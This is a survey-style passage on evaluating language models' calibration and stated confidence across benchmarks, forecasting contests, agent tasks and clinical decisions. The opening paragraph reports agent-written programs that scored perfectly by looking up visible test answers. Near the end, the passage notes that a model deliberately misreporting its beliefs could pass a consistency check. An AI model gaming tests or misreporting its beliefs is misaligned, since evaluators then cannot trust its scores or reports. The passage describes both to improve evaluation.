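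The same method can expose cheating that pass/fail grading rewards. The researchers had agents write prediction programs and let some of the agents see the test answers. Some of these programs got every answer right, often by looking up the answers. But even a perfect reader of the memos could expect to predict paper acceptance correctly only 90.9% of the time at medium difficulty, because the memos leave out part of what decides the outcome. When the researchers scored the same programs against the true probabilities instead of the recorded outcomes, the programs' average accuracy fell below what a perfect reader could expect.

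When the exact probabilities are known, researchers can also test the measures of calibration themselves. Dai and colleagues applied a measure that checks calibration within subgroups to the true probabilities, and the calibration error was above zero at every sample size they tried. A small calibration error on an ordinary test can therefore be due to chance.

A model that scores poorly on ProbabilityBench may not be misjudging its own uncertainty, because the score also depends on whether the model discovered the rule. A sensible respondent who has seen 25 examples but hasn't found the hiding place should say about 50% for the leak above, which carries a penalty of 0.15. The memos are also more uniform than real documents because they are built from fixed phrases.

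### Humanity's Last Exam since early 2025

Humanity's Last Exam asks for a confidence with every answer, and its published measure is the root-mean-square calibration error. This is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE.

Phan and colleagues report on the official leaderboard that models typically had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80% at the launch in early 2025. By August 2025, the leader on their list had 25% accuracy and a calibration error of 50%. In late November 2026, the leader had 55% accuracy and an error of 39%, while the second-place model had an error of 20%. The table adds some named models from their May 2026 leaderboard and, for Llama 4 Maverick, from their February list.

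| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Maximum average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39% | 94% |
| Second place, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 89% |

The last column is the sum of the other two. Average confidence can't be higher than this sum, because the calibration error is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. If a model always stated 90%, raising its accuracy from 10% to 55% would reduce its error from 80% to 35%. The leader's error could be smaller for the same reason, since its average confidence might still be as high as 94%. The second-place model must have been more cautious than the model in this example, since its confidence averaged at most about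 67%.

The selection of questions for the benchmark also inflated the early errors. A question went to review only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% to each of 100 answers and gets 20 wrong, then on a test of only those 20 questions it would have an accuracy of 0% and a calibration error of 80%. This effect is probably weaker for newer models, which were not used to select the questions, but it may persist if they make similar mistakes.

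Mistakes in the answer key can make a model look overconfident too. In 2025, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partly replicated the finding. The team has since created a version that it updates regularly.

Some newer results don't include calibration. The leaderboard lists 46.1% accuracy for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but no calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers' own reports also left out calibration, but their review didn't cover the GPT-6 models, so the newest system cards may include it.

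### Forecasting real events

Forecasters already answer in probabilities, and a model can't have memorized the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet. Everyone forecasts the same event, such as whether a law will pass by a certain date, so their Brier scores are easier to compare than those on ConfidenceBench, where each model predicts whether its own answer is right.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Its "dataset" questions come from sources such as economic and financial databases, and its "market" questions come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that republishes the results. The published scale runs from 0% to 100%, and an uninformed guess scores 50%. The original superforecasters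 and the newest models answered none of the same questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, as its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains.

An earlier report, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, put superforecasters ahead of GPT-4.5, with Brier scores of 0.081 and 0.101 respectively. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions, which no AI had done before. The system combines several models with its own news searches, so its result isn't the score of a single chatbot.

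"Statistically indistinguishable" is weaker than "equal", because a real difference can go unnoticed when margins of error are wide. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them, which becomes less reliable over time. In July it planned a new round for the fall.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the question, disputes the claim of parity. In spring 2026, its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* put the Brier score on market questions at about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. After the July announcement, the company's *Not So Fast* argued that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, can be answered from databases and don't test judgment about new situations.

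A more serious problem is that entrants see the current price for each market question, and that price is already a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) analyzed the results up to August 11. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 scored worse than they would have by copying the price. None reliably beat copying after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. A high score on market questions may therefore reflect knowing when to keep the market price as the forecast.

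People did better in another comparison, but its data are older. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports quarterly contests on Metaculus between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots. The professionals were ahead in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though their lead in one quarter could have been due to chance.

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so some researchers ask about past events and tell the model to answer as if the date were earlier. The model may then recall the outcome from its training data instead of forecasting it. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) hides every article published after the pretended date and drops questions that opened before the model's training data ended. Without search tools, GPT-5.4 got 69.2% of 120 questions right before the researchers dropped those questions and 52.7% afterward. The percentages imply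 that 55 questions remained and that GPT-5.4 had been right on about 83% of the 65 that were dropped. Some of the dropped questions may have been easier, but a gap of 30 points suggests that the model recalled many outcomes from its training data.

Searching can also leak outcomes. Across six models, average accuracy was 59% without search, 69% with articles from before the imagined date, and 89% with live web access, where a model could find reports of the outcome. A proper scoring rule can't detect this, just as it can't detect memorized exam questions.

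### Agents that predict their own success

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file search or a web browser. The most useful probability for someone about to give an agent a task is often the chance that it will succeed.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested agents' probability estimates on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the harder successor to SWE-bench. For each task, one agent wrote a patch and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the patch would pass. The second agent could read the code but not run it.

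| | Tasks solved | Average estimate after seeing the patch | AUROC before any work | AUROC after seeing the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success, and their estimates were also poor at separating good patches from bad ones, with AUROCs not far above 0.5. Estimates made before work began were slightly more informative for every model, though with 100 tasks this could be luck. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts from how hard the task is. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance before the work started because the solution depended on a setting's exact name, which it couldn't look up. The estimate rose to 82% once there was a tidy patch to look at, but the patch failed.

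Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters. It fell by similar amounts on tasks where Claude succeeded and tasks where it failed, so the later estimates were no more informative about which tasks Claude would complete.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. For GPT, ECE fell from 42 to 30 points, but the estimates dropped by about the same amount for good and bad patches. Simply rescaling the original estimates to fit the results cut ECE to 1 point. For Claude and Gemini, the estimates fell further for bad patches than for good ones, which suggests the agents had found real problems, though again the sample was too small to be sure.

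*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) considers how to score an agent that states a new probability at every step. A common shortcut is to average the agent's probabilities and calculate one Brier score from the average, but this can reward exaggeration. Suppose an agent believes it has a 50% chance of success at the first of two steps and an 80% chance at the second. If it states both probabilities truthfully, its average is 65%. If it states 100% at the second step instead, the average rises to 75%, which is closer to the 80% it now believes, so its expected score improves.

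Their solution is to score every step separately against the final outcome and then combine the scores:

total score = Σ*wₜS*(*qₜ*, *a*),

where *qₜ* is the probability stated at step *t*, *a* is 1 if the task eventually succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, *S* is a strictly proper score, and the weights *wₜ* are positive and fixed in advance. Honesty gives the best expected score at each step, so it also gives the best expected total. The researchers usually give early steps more weight, because a misjudgment there can affect everything that follows.

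One test asked an open model, Gemma 4 31B, for the probability of success on each of 201 customer-service tasks from Tau2-Bench. Most of its answers were close to 90%, 95% or 100%. Rescaling them to match actual success rates improved the average log score by 5.67 but changed AUROC, which measures how well the probabilities rank successes above failures, by only 0.010. Before rescaling, the log score was 5.66 worse than that of a constant forecast equal to the overall success rate. Afterwards, it was 0.008 better, so the rescaled probabilities were no longer overconfident but gave almost no useful information beyond the overall success rate.

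A difference as large as 5.66 must come mainly from failed tasks that the model had given almost exactly 100%, since a failure at 95% adds only 3.0 to the log loss. The size of the difference therefore depends on how the researchers limit the penalty for reports so close to 100%, and it shouldn't be read as a general measure of how bad the probabilities were.

Unfinished tasks also complicate scoring. Of 500 attempts at WebShop, a simulated online store, the model finished 163 and reached the step limit in 145. Raghu and colleagues excluded the other 192 because malformed output had ended them early. The attempts that reached the limit were three times as long as the finished ones, which suggests that their tasks were harder, but the model's average confidence was almost the same in both groups. Leaving out the unfinished attempts would hide this. The model had not done any better, but counting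 these attempts as failures improved its average log score from −0.816 to −0.657 because its rescaled probabilities of success were already low.

A user may only need to know which tasks to hand over to an agent. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore also measures an agent's success rate when it attempts only the half of the tasks on which its early confidence is highest. Rescaling the confidence scores can't improve this success rate if the tasks stay in the same order.

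### How much the rankings change

On ConfidenceBench, ranking the 15 models by Brier score instead of accuracy moves none of them by more than three places, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.91. This agreement is partly built into the score. If a model gets more than half its answers right and always states its own accuracy as its confidence, its Brier score improves as its accuracy rises.

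The order changes more if each model's Brier score is compared with the score it would have got by giving its overall accuracy as its probability on every question. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both score 0.103, but Opus improves on that baseline by 44% and Gemini by only 28%. Gemini answers more questions correctly, while Opus's probabilities are a better guide to which answers to check. The human volunteer improves on the baseline by about 50%, more than any model.

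| | Rank by accuracy | Rank by Brier score | Rank by improvement on a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 8 | 6 |

The models ranked second to fifth in the last column are within about two percentage points of each other, so their order means little. Nano's rank depends partly on the 25% that the researchers assigned to its refusals.

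Ranking models by calibration error alone changes the order much more. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model ranked 20th, with 20.3% accuracy, has the second-lowest calibration error, 34%, compared with 39% for the leader. But calibration error ignores both accuracy and discrimination, so it would be a poor way to choose a model. On the software tasks, GPT-5.2 Codex solved more than Claude Opus 4.5 but overestimated its success by 38 points, compared with 34 for Opus. Someone who could run the project's tests would still have reason to prefer GPT-5.2 Codex, but there is little reason to trust either model's estimate of its own success.

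## How the way of measuring confidence changes the result

A model that states 95% on nearly every task may have no better estimate, or the tester may have asked in a way that doesn't elicit one. Testers commonly get a confidence number in four ways: stated probability, token probability, sampled agreement, and P(True), which is the probability that the model replies "True" when shown an answer and asked whether it is true.

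| Measure | What the model receives | What the tester calculates | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | The question and a request for an answer and a number | The number, converted to a scale from 0 to 1 | Text |
| Token probability | The question, the answer and any text between them | The combined probability of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | The question, a proposed answer and the choice "True" or "False" | The probability of "True" as a share of the total for both replies | Token probabilities |
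| Sampled agreement | The same question several times | The share of runs that give the most common answer | Text from several runs |

### The written number

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state calibrated confidence in its own answers, which they believed nobody had done before. They used about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each paired with GPT-3's answer and its success rate on that type of question. On test questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), against 0.374 for token probabilities and 0.341 for giving the same confidence every time. On multiplication and division, token probabilities did better, scoring 0.104 against 0.155 for stated confidence.

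A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that chatbots could often do this without special training. The researchers asked the models for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. On trivia questions, GPT-3.5's stated probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6.8 points, compared with 14.0 for what the paper calls the model's conditional probability. Because many companies didn't offer token probabilities, the researchers estimated the conditional probability from ten answers to each question, so they were comparing stated probability with sampled agreement.

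Asking for several guesses, each with a probability, improved calibration further. On science questions, GPT-4's ECE fell from 20.1 points with one guess to 5.6 with four.

Newer models readily give a number but use few of the available values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. None used more than 28 of the 101 values, and each model's three most common values made up at least 78% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were right.

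Every model did better with a scale from 0 to 20 than with the usual scale. On a measure of how much of the available information the stated confidence captures, where 1 means all of it, GPT-5.2 improved from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini from 0.74 to 0.79. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, models still clustered near the top. A 90 on that scale converts to only 75%, so a model that writes 90 out of habit appears less confident than it would on the usual scale.

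In an extreme case, a model's numerical confidence ratings provide almost no information. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers on one benchmark. When the model rated its confidence on a scale of ten labeled classes, its ratings varied enough to analyze.

### The probability of the answer's tokens

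In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that the model was well calibrated only when it saw the options and answered with a letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

When a model answers without lettered options, its probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Translation has the same problem at almost every word. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) found little or no correlation, in two translation models, between token probabilities and stated confidence in the same words.

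Training a model as a chatbot also tends to push its token probabilities toward 0 and 1. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected this by raising each option's probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For example, this turns 0.97 on one option and 0.01 on each of three others into about 0.68 and 0.11.

This correction doesn't solve a newer problem with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model is counting the numbers in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 and its reasoning ends with "so there are 76 numbers". The model will then give the answer 76 a probability close to 1. If it had forgotten to count one end of the list and written "so there are 75 numbers", it would give 75 a probability close to 1 instead. In both cases the reasoning already states an answer, so the high probability shows only that the final answer matches the reasoning.

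Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this explanation on models that answer questions about images. They took 3,900 replies in which the reasoning mentioned the final answer, hid every mention, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. Their measure is 1 if rejecting answers in order, starting with the least confident, removes every error before any right answer, and 0 if it does no better than rejecting at random. Token probabilities scored 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Hiding the mentions raised the score to 0.48, while hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

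A tester could read the probability partway through the reasoning, but the probability may not rise gradually. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that a single sentence usually moves the model from uncertainty to its final answer. One Gemma 4 model typically reached that sentence after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Before that sentence, the probability mostly reflects what the model would have said without reasoning.

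### Judging an answer true or false

P(True) also comes from Kadavath and colleagues. The evaluator gives the model a question and a proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.60 and "False" 0.15, the share for "True" is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. Because the possible replies are the same for every question, this method doesn't penalize a proposed answer for being long or having many possible wordings.

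The main weakness of P(True) is that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 examples improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question also helped with short answers, but it helped less with code and math problems.

Those models had at most 52 billion parameters and did not reason at length by default. In Welch and colleagues' tests on math questions with images, prompting an ordinary model to reason raised the score of a similar yes-or-no question from 0.47 to 0.56. With a version of the model trained to reason, the score was 0.29.

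### Agreement between runs

Sampled agreement can still reveal uncertainty when a model reasons, because separate runs may end in different answers. On the same math questions, agreement over ten runs scored 0.35 for the ordinary model and 0.77 for the version trained to reason, while token probability's score fell from 0.43 to 0.01. For identifying pet breeds, where reasoning did not improve accuracy, agreement's score fell from 0.53 to 0.22, although Welch and colleagues call the measure robust.

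Measuring confidence by agreement between runs also requires a rule for deciding when two answers match. Tian and colleagues had a language model judge whether differently worded answers meant the same thing. This would be harder for software patches, since two working patches can have entirely different code. Agreement doesn't reveal an error that the model repeats on every run, and if the tester turns off randomness in the model's choice of tokens, the runs will normally all agree.

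### The same answer after different prompts

Findings differ on which measure is better. Tian and colleagues favored stated probabilities, but Kumaran found that token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better in four models that did not reason first. The AUROC was 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities and 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated as a number from 0 to 100.

Kim and Kang show that part of the disagreement could come from the text before the answer. Of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed, some measured the model's confidence after a prompt that asked only for an answer, others used a prompt that also asked for confidence, and some did not fully specify the prompt.

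In their own experiment, Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, giving 20 combinations of model and question set. Each model answered every question once under Tian and colleagues' prompt, which asks for a short guess and its probability. Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated probability and its right-or-wrong mark fixed, and calculated the answer's token probability twice, once after the plain question and once after the original prompt.

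| Average over 20 combinations | After the plain question | After the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| ECE of token probability | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| ECE of stated probability | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| AUROC of token probability | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| AUROC of stated probability | 0.702 | 0.702 |

The average ECE of the token probabilities barely changed because large changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Token probabilities were usually too low after the plain question and always too high after the original prompt. The plain question therefore tended to give better calibration when a model got few answers right, and the original prompt when it got many right.

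Changing the prompt shifted the gap in expected calibration error (ECE) between stated and token probability by 0.287 on average. That is almost as large as the gap itself, which had an average size of 0.304 after the plain question. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the prompt also changed which method was better.

The ranking of the answers changed too. The AUROC of the token probabilities rose in all 20 combinations, and the average went from well below that of the stated probabilities to above it. The method with the higher AUROC changed in 8 combinations, counting only statistically clear cases.

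Most of this came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Asking for a probability as well had little effect on the ranking. A likely explanation is that a model may start its answer to a plain question with a full sentence, so a name on its own gets a low probability even if the model is sure of it. The effect was much smaller when models chose a lettered option and both prompts asked for a letter. In that case, the gap in ECE changed by 0.071 on average, and changing the prompt never changed which method had the better AUROC.

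The way answers were marked also affected the results. Requiring an exact match with a reference answer lowered accuracy from 49% to 39% on three of the question sets. It changed the gap in ECE by 0.181 after the plain question, but by only 0.005 after the original prompt.

The prompt still needs to stay the same when the token probabilities are rescaled. When Kim and Kang fitted a correction with one prompt and applied it with the other, the average Brier score was 0.05 to 0.15 worse than with a correction fitted to the prompt in use, depending on the type of correction and which prompt it came from. They saw similar shifts in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but didn't test closed models, long answers or models that reason before answering.

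### Rating an answer from somewhere else

Kim and Kang also had the models rate answers that the researchers supplied. They put an answer where the model's own guess would normally go, and the model wrote only the probability. They did not state in the prompt who had written the answer.

The models rated absurd answers low, giving an average probability of 18% to answers that belonged to a different question. They were much worse at telling a correct answer from a plausible wrong one by another model. The correct answer got only 5.6 percentage points more on average, and in 22% of pairs the wrong answer got the higher probability.

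The wording of a correct answer made a larger difference. For the trivia questions, the benchmark lists several acceptable forms of each answer. The main form scored 11.4 points higher than the first alternative listed. When the researchers used that alternative, plausible wrong answers scored 1.9 points higher than correct ones.

When a model had got a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct answer. Good calibration on a model's own answers is therefore weak evidence that it can check answers from other sources. Kim and Kang recommend calibrating a model used as a checker on answers from the source it will check.

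### Words, numbers and "I don't know"

A model may express doubt in a sentence but not in a number. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode turned off. In one of their stories, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case, and it is not in the black one. The question is whether it is in the yellow one. It could be in either the yellow or the white case, so the model should express uncertainty. There were 300 stories like this and 150 in which the evidence settled the question.

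The researchers gave the model three ways to respond. It could complete a sentence beginning "The stamp", using "might be" to express doubt or "is" to express certainty. It could answer or say "I don't know". Or it could rate its confidence from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain). In the uncertain stories, it wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when completing the sentence, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when rating its confidence.

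Any rating below 5 counted as uncertain, so a stricter cutoff could only have raised the 80%. But the number prompt is ambiguous. The model had to rate its confidence about the answer without giving one, so a 5 could mean confidence that the evidence didn't settle the question.

The researchers then looked for patterns of activity inside the model that led it to write words such as "might". Amplifying 20 of these patterns corrected about 94% of the 34 sentence errors they tested and 30 of the 82 failures to abstain, but only 1 of the 241 wrong ratings. In those wrong ratings, the model gave the token "5" an average probability of 0.95, which left little room for amplification to change the result. At least in this model, the same internal signal of uncertainty can therefore affect words much more than numbers.

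Other studies give mixed results on whether words work better than numbers. Tian and colleagues found that numbers worked at least as well as words. In Marashian and colleagues' translation tests, labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain" were better calibrated than numbers, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12 and 9 points for the two models, against 26 and 24 for numbers. But the labels were the best method for detecting one model's mistakes and the worst, apart from random guessing, for detecting the other's.

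To score confidence expressed in words, the tester has to turn the words into probabilities. Tian and colleagues first used the probabilities that 123 people in a survey attached to phrases such as "likely". On science questions, this gave GPT-4 an expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.8 points. When they instead used how often GPT-4 was right when it used each phrase on a separate set of questions, the ECE fell to 2.8 points.

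### What an evaluator has to fix and report

To make stated probabilities comparable between models, evaluators should use the same wording for every model and publish the full prompt, including any hidden instructions and the number of guesses requested. The prompt should also specify when the model states its probability. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a model will solve a problem, stated before it reasons, from the probability that a finished answer is right. If a model solves a problem in six runs out of ten, the best estimate beforehand is 60% on every run. Afterwards, a model that can check its work should state a high probability on the six successful runs and a low one on the other four.

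A report should also describe the confidence scale, including its endpoints, its steps, what they mean and how often the model used each value. An ECE calculated mostly from answers at 95% and 100% provides little evidence of how the model would do at 60%. Kim and Kang recommend reporting AUROC alongside ECE.

The evaluator must also say whether the model rated its own answer, one from another source, or the best of several guesses. The exact text of the answer and the rule for marking it also matter. If one model rates its own answers and another rates supplied ones, their scores measure different abilities.

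The way an evaluator handles refusals can change the score, even when the model's other answers stay the same. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions and refuses the other 20. It states 90% confidence in each answer and gets 72 right. If the evaluator leaves out the refusals, the model's Brier score is 0.09. If the evaluator replaces each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, as ConfidenceBench did, the expected score is 0.11. If the evaluator instead requires the model to guess, and it states 60% confidence in each guess but gets only 4 of the 20 right, the score is 0.136.

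Including the guesses can also improve the score. When Zong and colleagues required GPT-5 mini to guess after each "I don't know", its Brier score improved from 0.206 on the answers it had chosen to give to 0.186 when the guesses were included. If a report gives the number of refusals and both scores, readers can compare the model with others scored either way.

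## Whether stated probabilities match what models do and know

Even when evaluators use the same prompt and scale for every model, a stated probability can be inaccurate or fail to match the model's behavior. Suppose a model reads patients' records and gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of heart disease. The number is inaccurate if half of them have the disease. It also fails to match the model's behavior if the model treats those patients as though the chance were 80% when asked in another conversation what to do.

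A model may overestimate a risk, report that estimate and act on it, or it may state an accurate probability but decide on some other basis. Brier scores and calibration measures test only accuracy, which matters most to someone deciding whether to trust a diagnosis. A developer may need to know what the model acts on. For example, if a medical agent stops asking a patient questions too early, the cause could be overconfidence about the diagnosis or reluctance to bother the patient, and these need different remedies.

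### What it means to call the number a belief

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from interpretationism, the view that a system has a belief if its actions are predictable enough from the assumption that it is rational and holds that belief. If a model gives a diagnosis a 30% probability, calling that 30% a belief means that it helps predict what the model will do, such as whether it recommends a test or accepts a bet on the diagnosis.

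This turns a philosophical question into one that researchers can test, and the answer can be a matter of degree. A single contradiction doesn't settle the question. Smolin and Wilder point out that people also break the rules of probability and change their answers when a question is reworded, but it is still useful to say that people have beliefs.

### A probability in one conversation, a decision in another

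In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) worked out the conditions a stated probability must meet if it is the belief behind a model's decisions. They asked for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another, so that the model couldn't adjust its decision to fit a number it had just written. Researchers studying people can't separate the two as cleanly, because stating a belief may influence what a person does next.

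If a model's stated probability reflects all the information the model has, its decision should not help predict the truth any better. Suppose a model states a 60% probability of disease for each of 100 patients, and 60 of them have the disease. In separate conversations, it diagnoses the disease in 50 of them and rules it out in the other 50. If the model could not tell these patients apart, about 30 in each group would have the disease. Suppose instead that 40 of the 50 it diagnosed have the disease, and only 20 of the others. The decisions then help identify which patients have the disease, while the stated probabilities do not. Someone who saw the decisions could predict 80% for the first group and 40% for the second, which would reduce the average squared error from 0.24 to 0.20, or by 17%. An ordinary calibration test would not detect this, because 60% is perfectly calibrated for these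 patients.

In symbols, if *p* is the belief, *a* the decision and *θ* the truth, then

Pr(*a* | *p*, *θ*) = Pr(*a* | *p*).

This holds even if the model decides partly at random, since random variation contains no information about the patient. The tester doesn't need to know how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm. But the proof assumes that these preferences depend only on the decision and whether the patient has the disease. Without that assumption, any behavior would be consistent with any belief, because the model might prefer to diagnose certain kinds of patients.

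A model that stated random numbers and made random decisions would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues also check whether decisions shift steadily as the stated probability rises. If a model could only diagnose the disease or rule it out, the share of patients diagnosed should never fall as the probability rises. But their models could also defer, and a model may defer mostly at middling probabilities. The researchers sort the patients into five groups by stated probability and look for a set of values for the three decisions that makes the average value rise from each group to the next. Each value represents how much more a decision is worth when the disease is present than when it is absent, perhaps 0 for ruling it out, 0.4 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it. If no set of values works, the stated probabilities can't be the beliefs behind the decisions, even if the model acts partly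 at random.

### Results on four clinical tasks

Two of the tasks used real data, on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two, on fever and crying in children, used statistical models of patients built by an expert in pediatric medicine. The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, and the smaller open model Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, repeating each case five times.

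To measure the extra information in the decisions, they trained one program to predict the truth from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from both the probability and the decision. Both programs could learn to correct overconfidence, so that correction alone would not give the second an advantage. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error on cases not used in training.

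| | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4% | 9.9% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Crying | 6.3% | 6.9% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Fever | −0.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% |
| Average | 6.2% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 15.2% |

A separate statistical test detected extra information in the decisions in all 16 combinations of model and task. Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities are imperfect summaries of what the models act on, but that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. They are small on average, and the decisions of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 added almost nothing on fever and diabetes, but on heart disease they reduced the error by 10% to 22%. The averages are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's average runs from −5% to 15%.

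Decisions usually moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations, and the results in 6 more were consistent with decisions that never moved the wrong way. The one violation was Llama on fever. A stated probability can be a good guide to a model's decisions without containing all the information behind them. For example, DeepSeek-R1's decisions about heart disease followed its stated probabilities especially steadily but also revealed a lot that those probabilities left out.

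Noise may account for some of that missing information. When the researchers repeated a request for a probability, the answers had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Suppose a model's decisions reflect a steady belief of 60%, but it states 50% in one conversation and 70% in the next. A decision in a third conversation would provide information missing from either number, even though the model isn't withholding anything. Rounding has a similar effect, since two patients with slightly different risks may both get 70%. Rescaling the stated probabilities to match actual frequencies didn't remove the discrepancies, because it can't separate patients who received the same number.

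The same models were less consistent when Yamin and colleagues checked their probabilities against each other. If a model states that 30% of patients like this one have high blood pressure, and that the risk of diabetes is 60% with it and 20% without it, then its stated overall risk of diabetes should be 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%. Models typically broke this rule by much more than a conventional statistical program trained on the true probabilities did, and no model was consistently best. A model can therefore act on its stated probabilities even when they contradict each other.

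Yamin and colleagues prove that a tester who has only probabilities, decisions and outcomes, and who assumes nothing about the model's preferences, can check nothing beyond their two conditions. A model that passes behaves like some roughly rational decision maker who believes the stated probabilities. Passing doesn't prove that the model holds those beliefs, and a sophisticated model that misreported its beliefs on purpose could also pass.

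### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder allow for noise in the answers. They treat a belief as a hidden number that each answer reflects imperfectly, and test whether one such number can explain many different answers about the same case.

The study used 500 cases from each of three settings. In the first, the model judges whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to find the werewolf hidden among them, and judges whether a particular player is the werewolf. In the third, it predicts which of two versions of a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

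The model received 16 separate requests for every case. Some asked for a probability, either as a number or in words. Others asked for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out, and many of these came with an explicit rule. For example, the model might be told to act if the probability is above 33%, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to treat acting as a bet at 2:1 odds. Someone who wanted the best expected result would make the same decision under all three rules.

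If *z* is the hidden belief and *P* the probability that the model decides to act, their statistical model is

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *α* + *β* ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)).

The values of *α* and *β* are fixed for each request, so each request has one tipping point, a belief at which the model is as likely to act as not. The researchers infer *z* for a new case from some of the model's answers and then predict the others.

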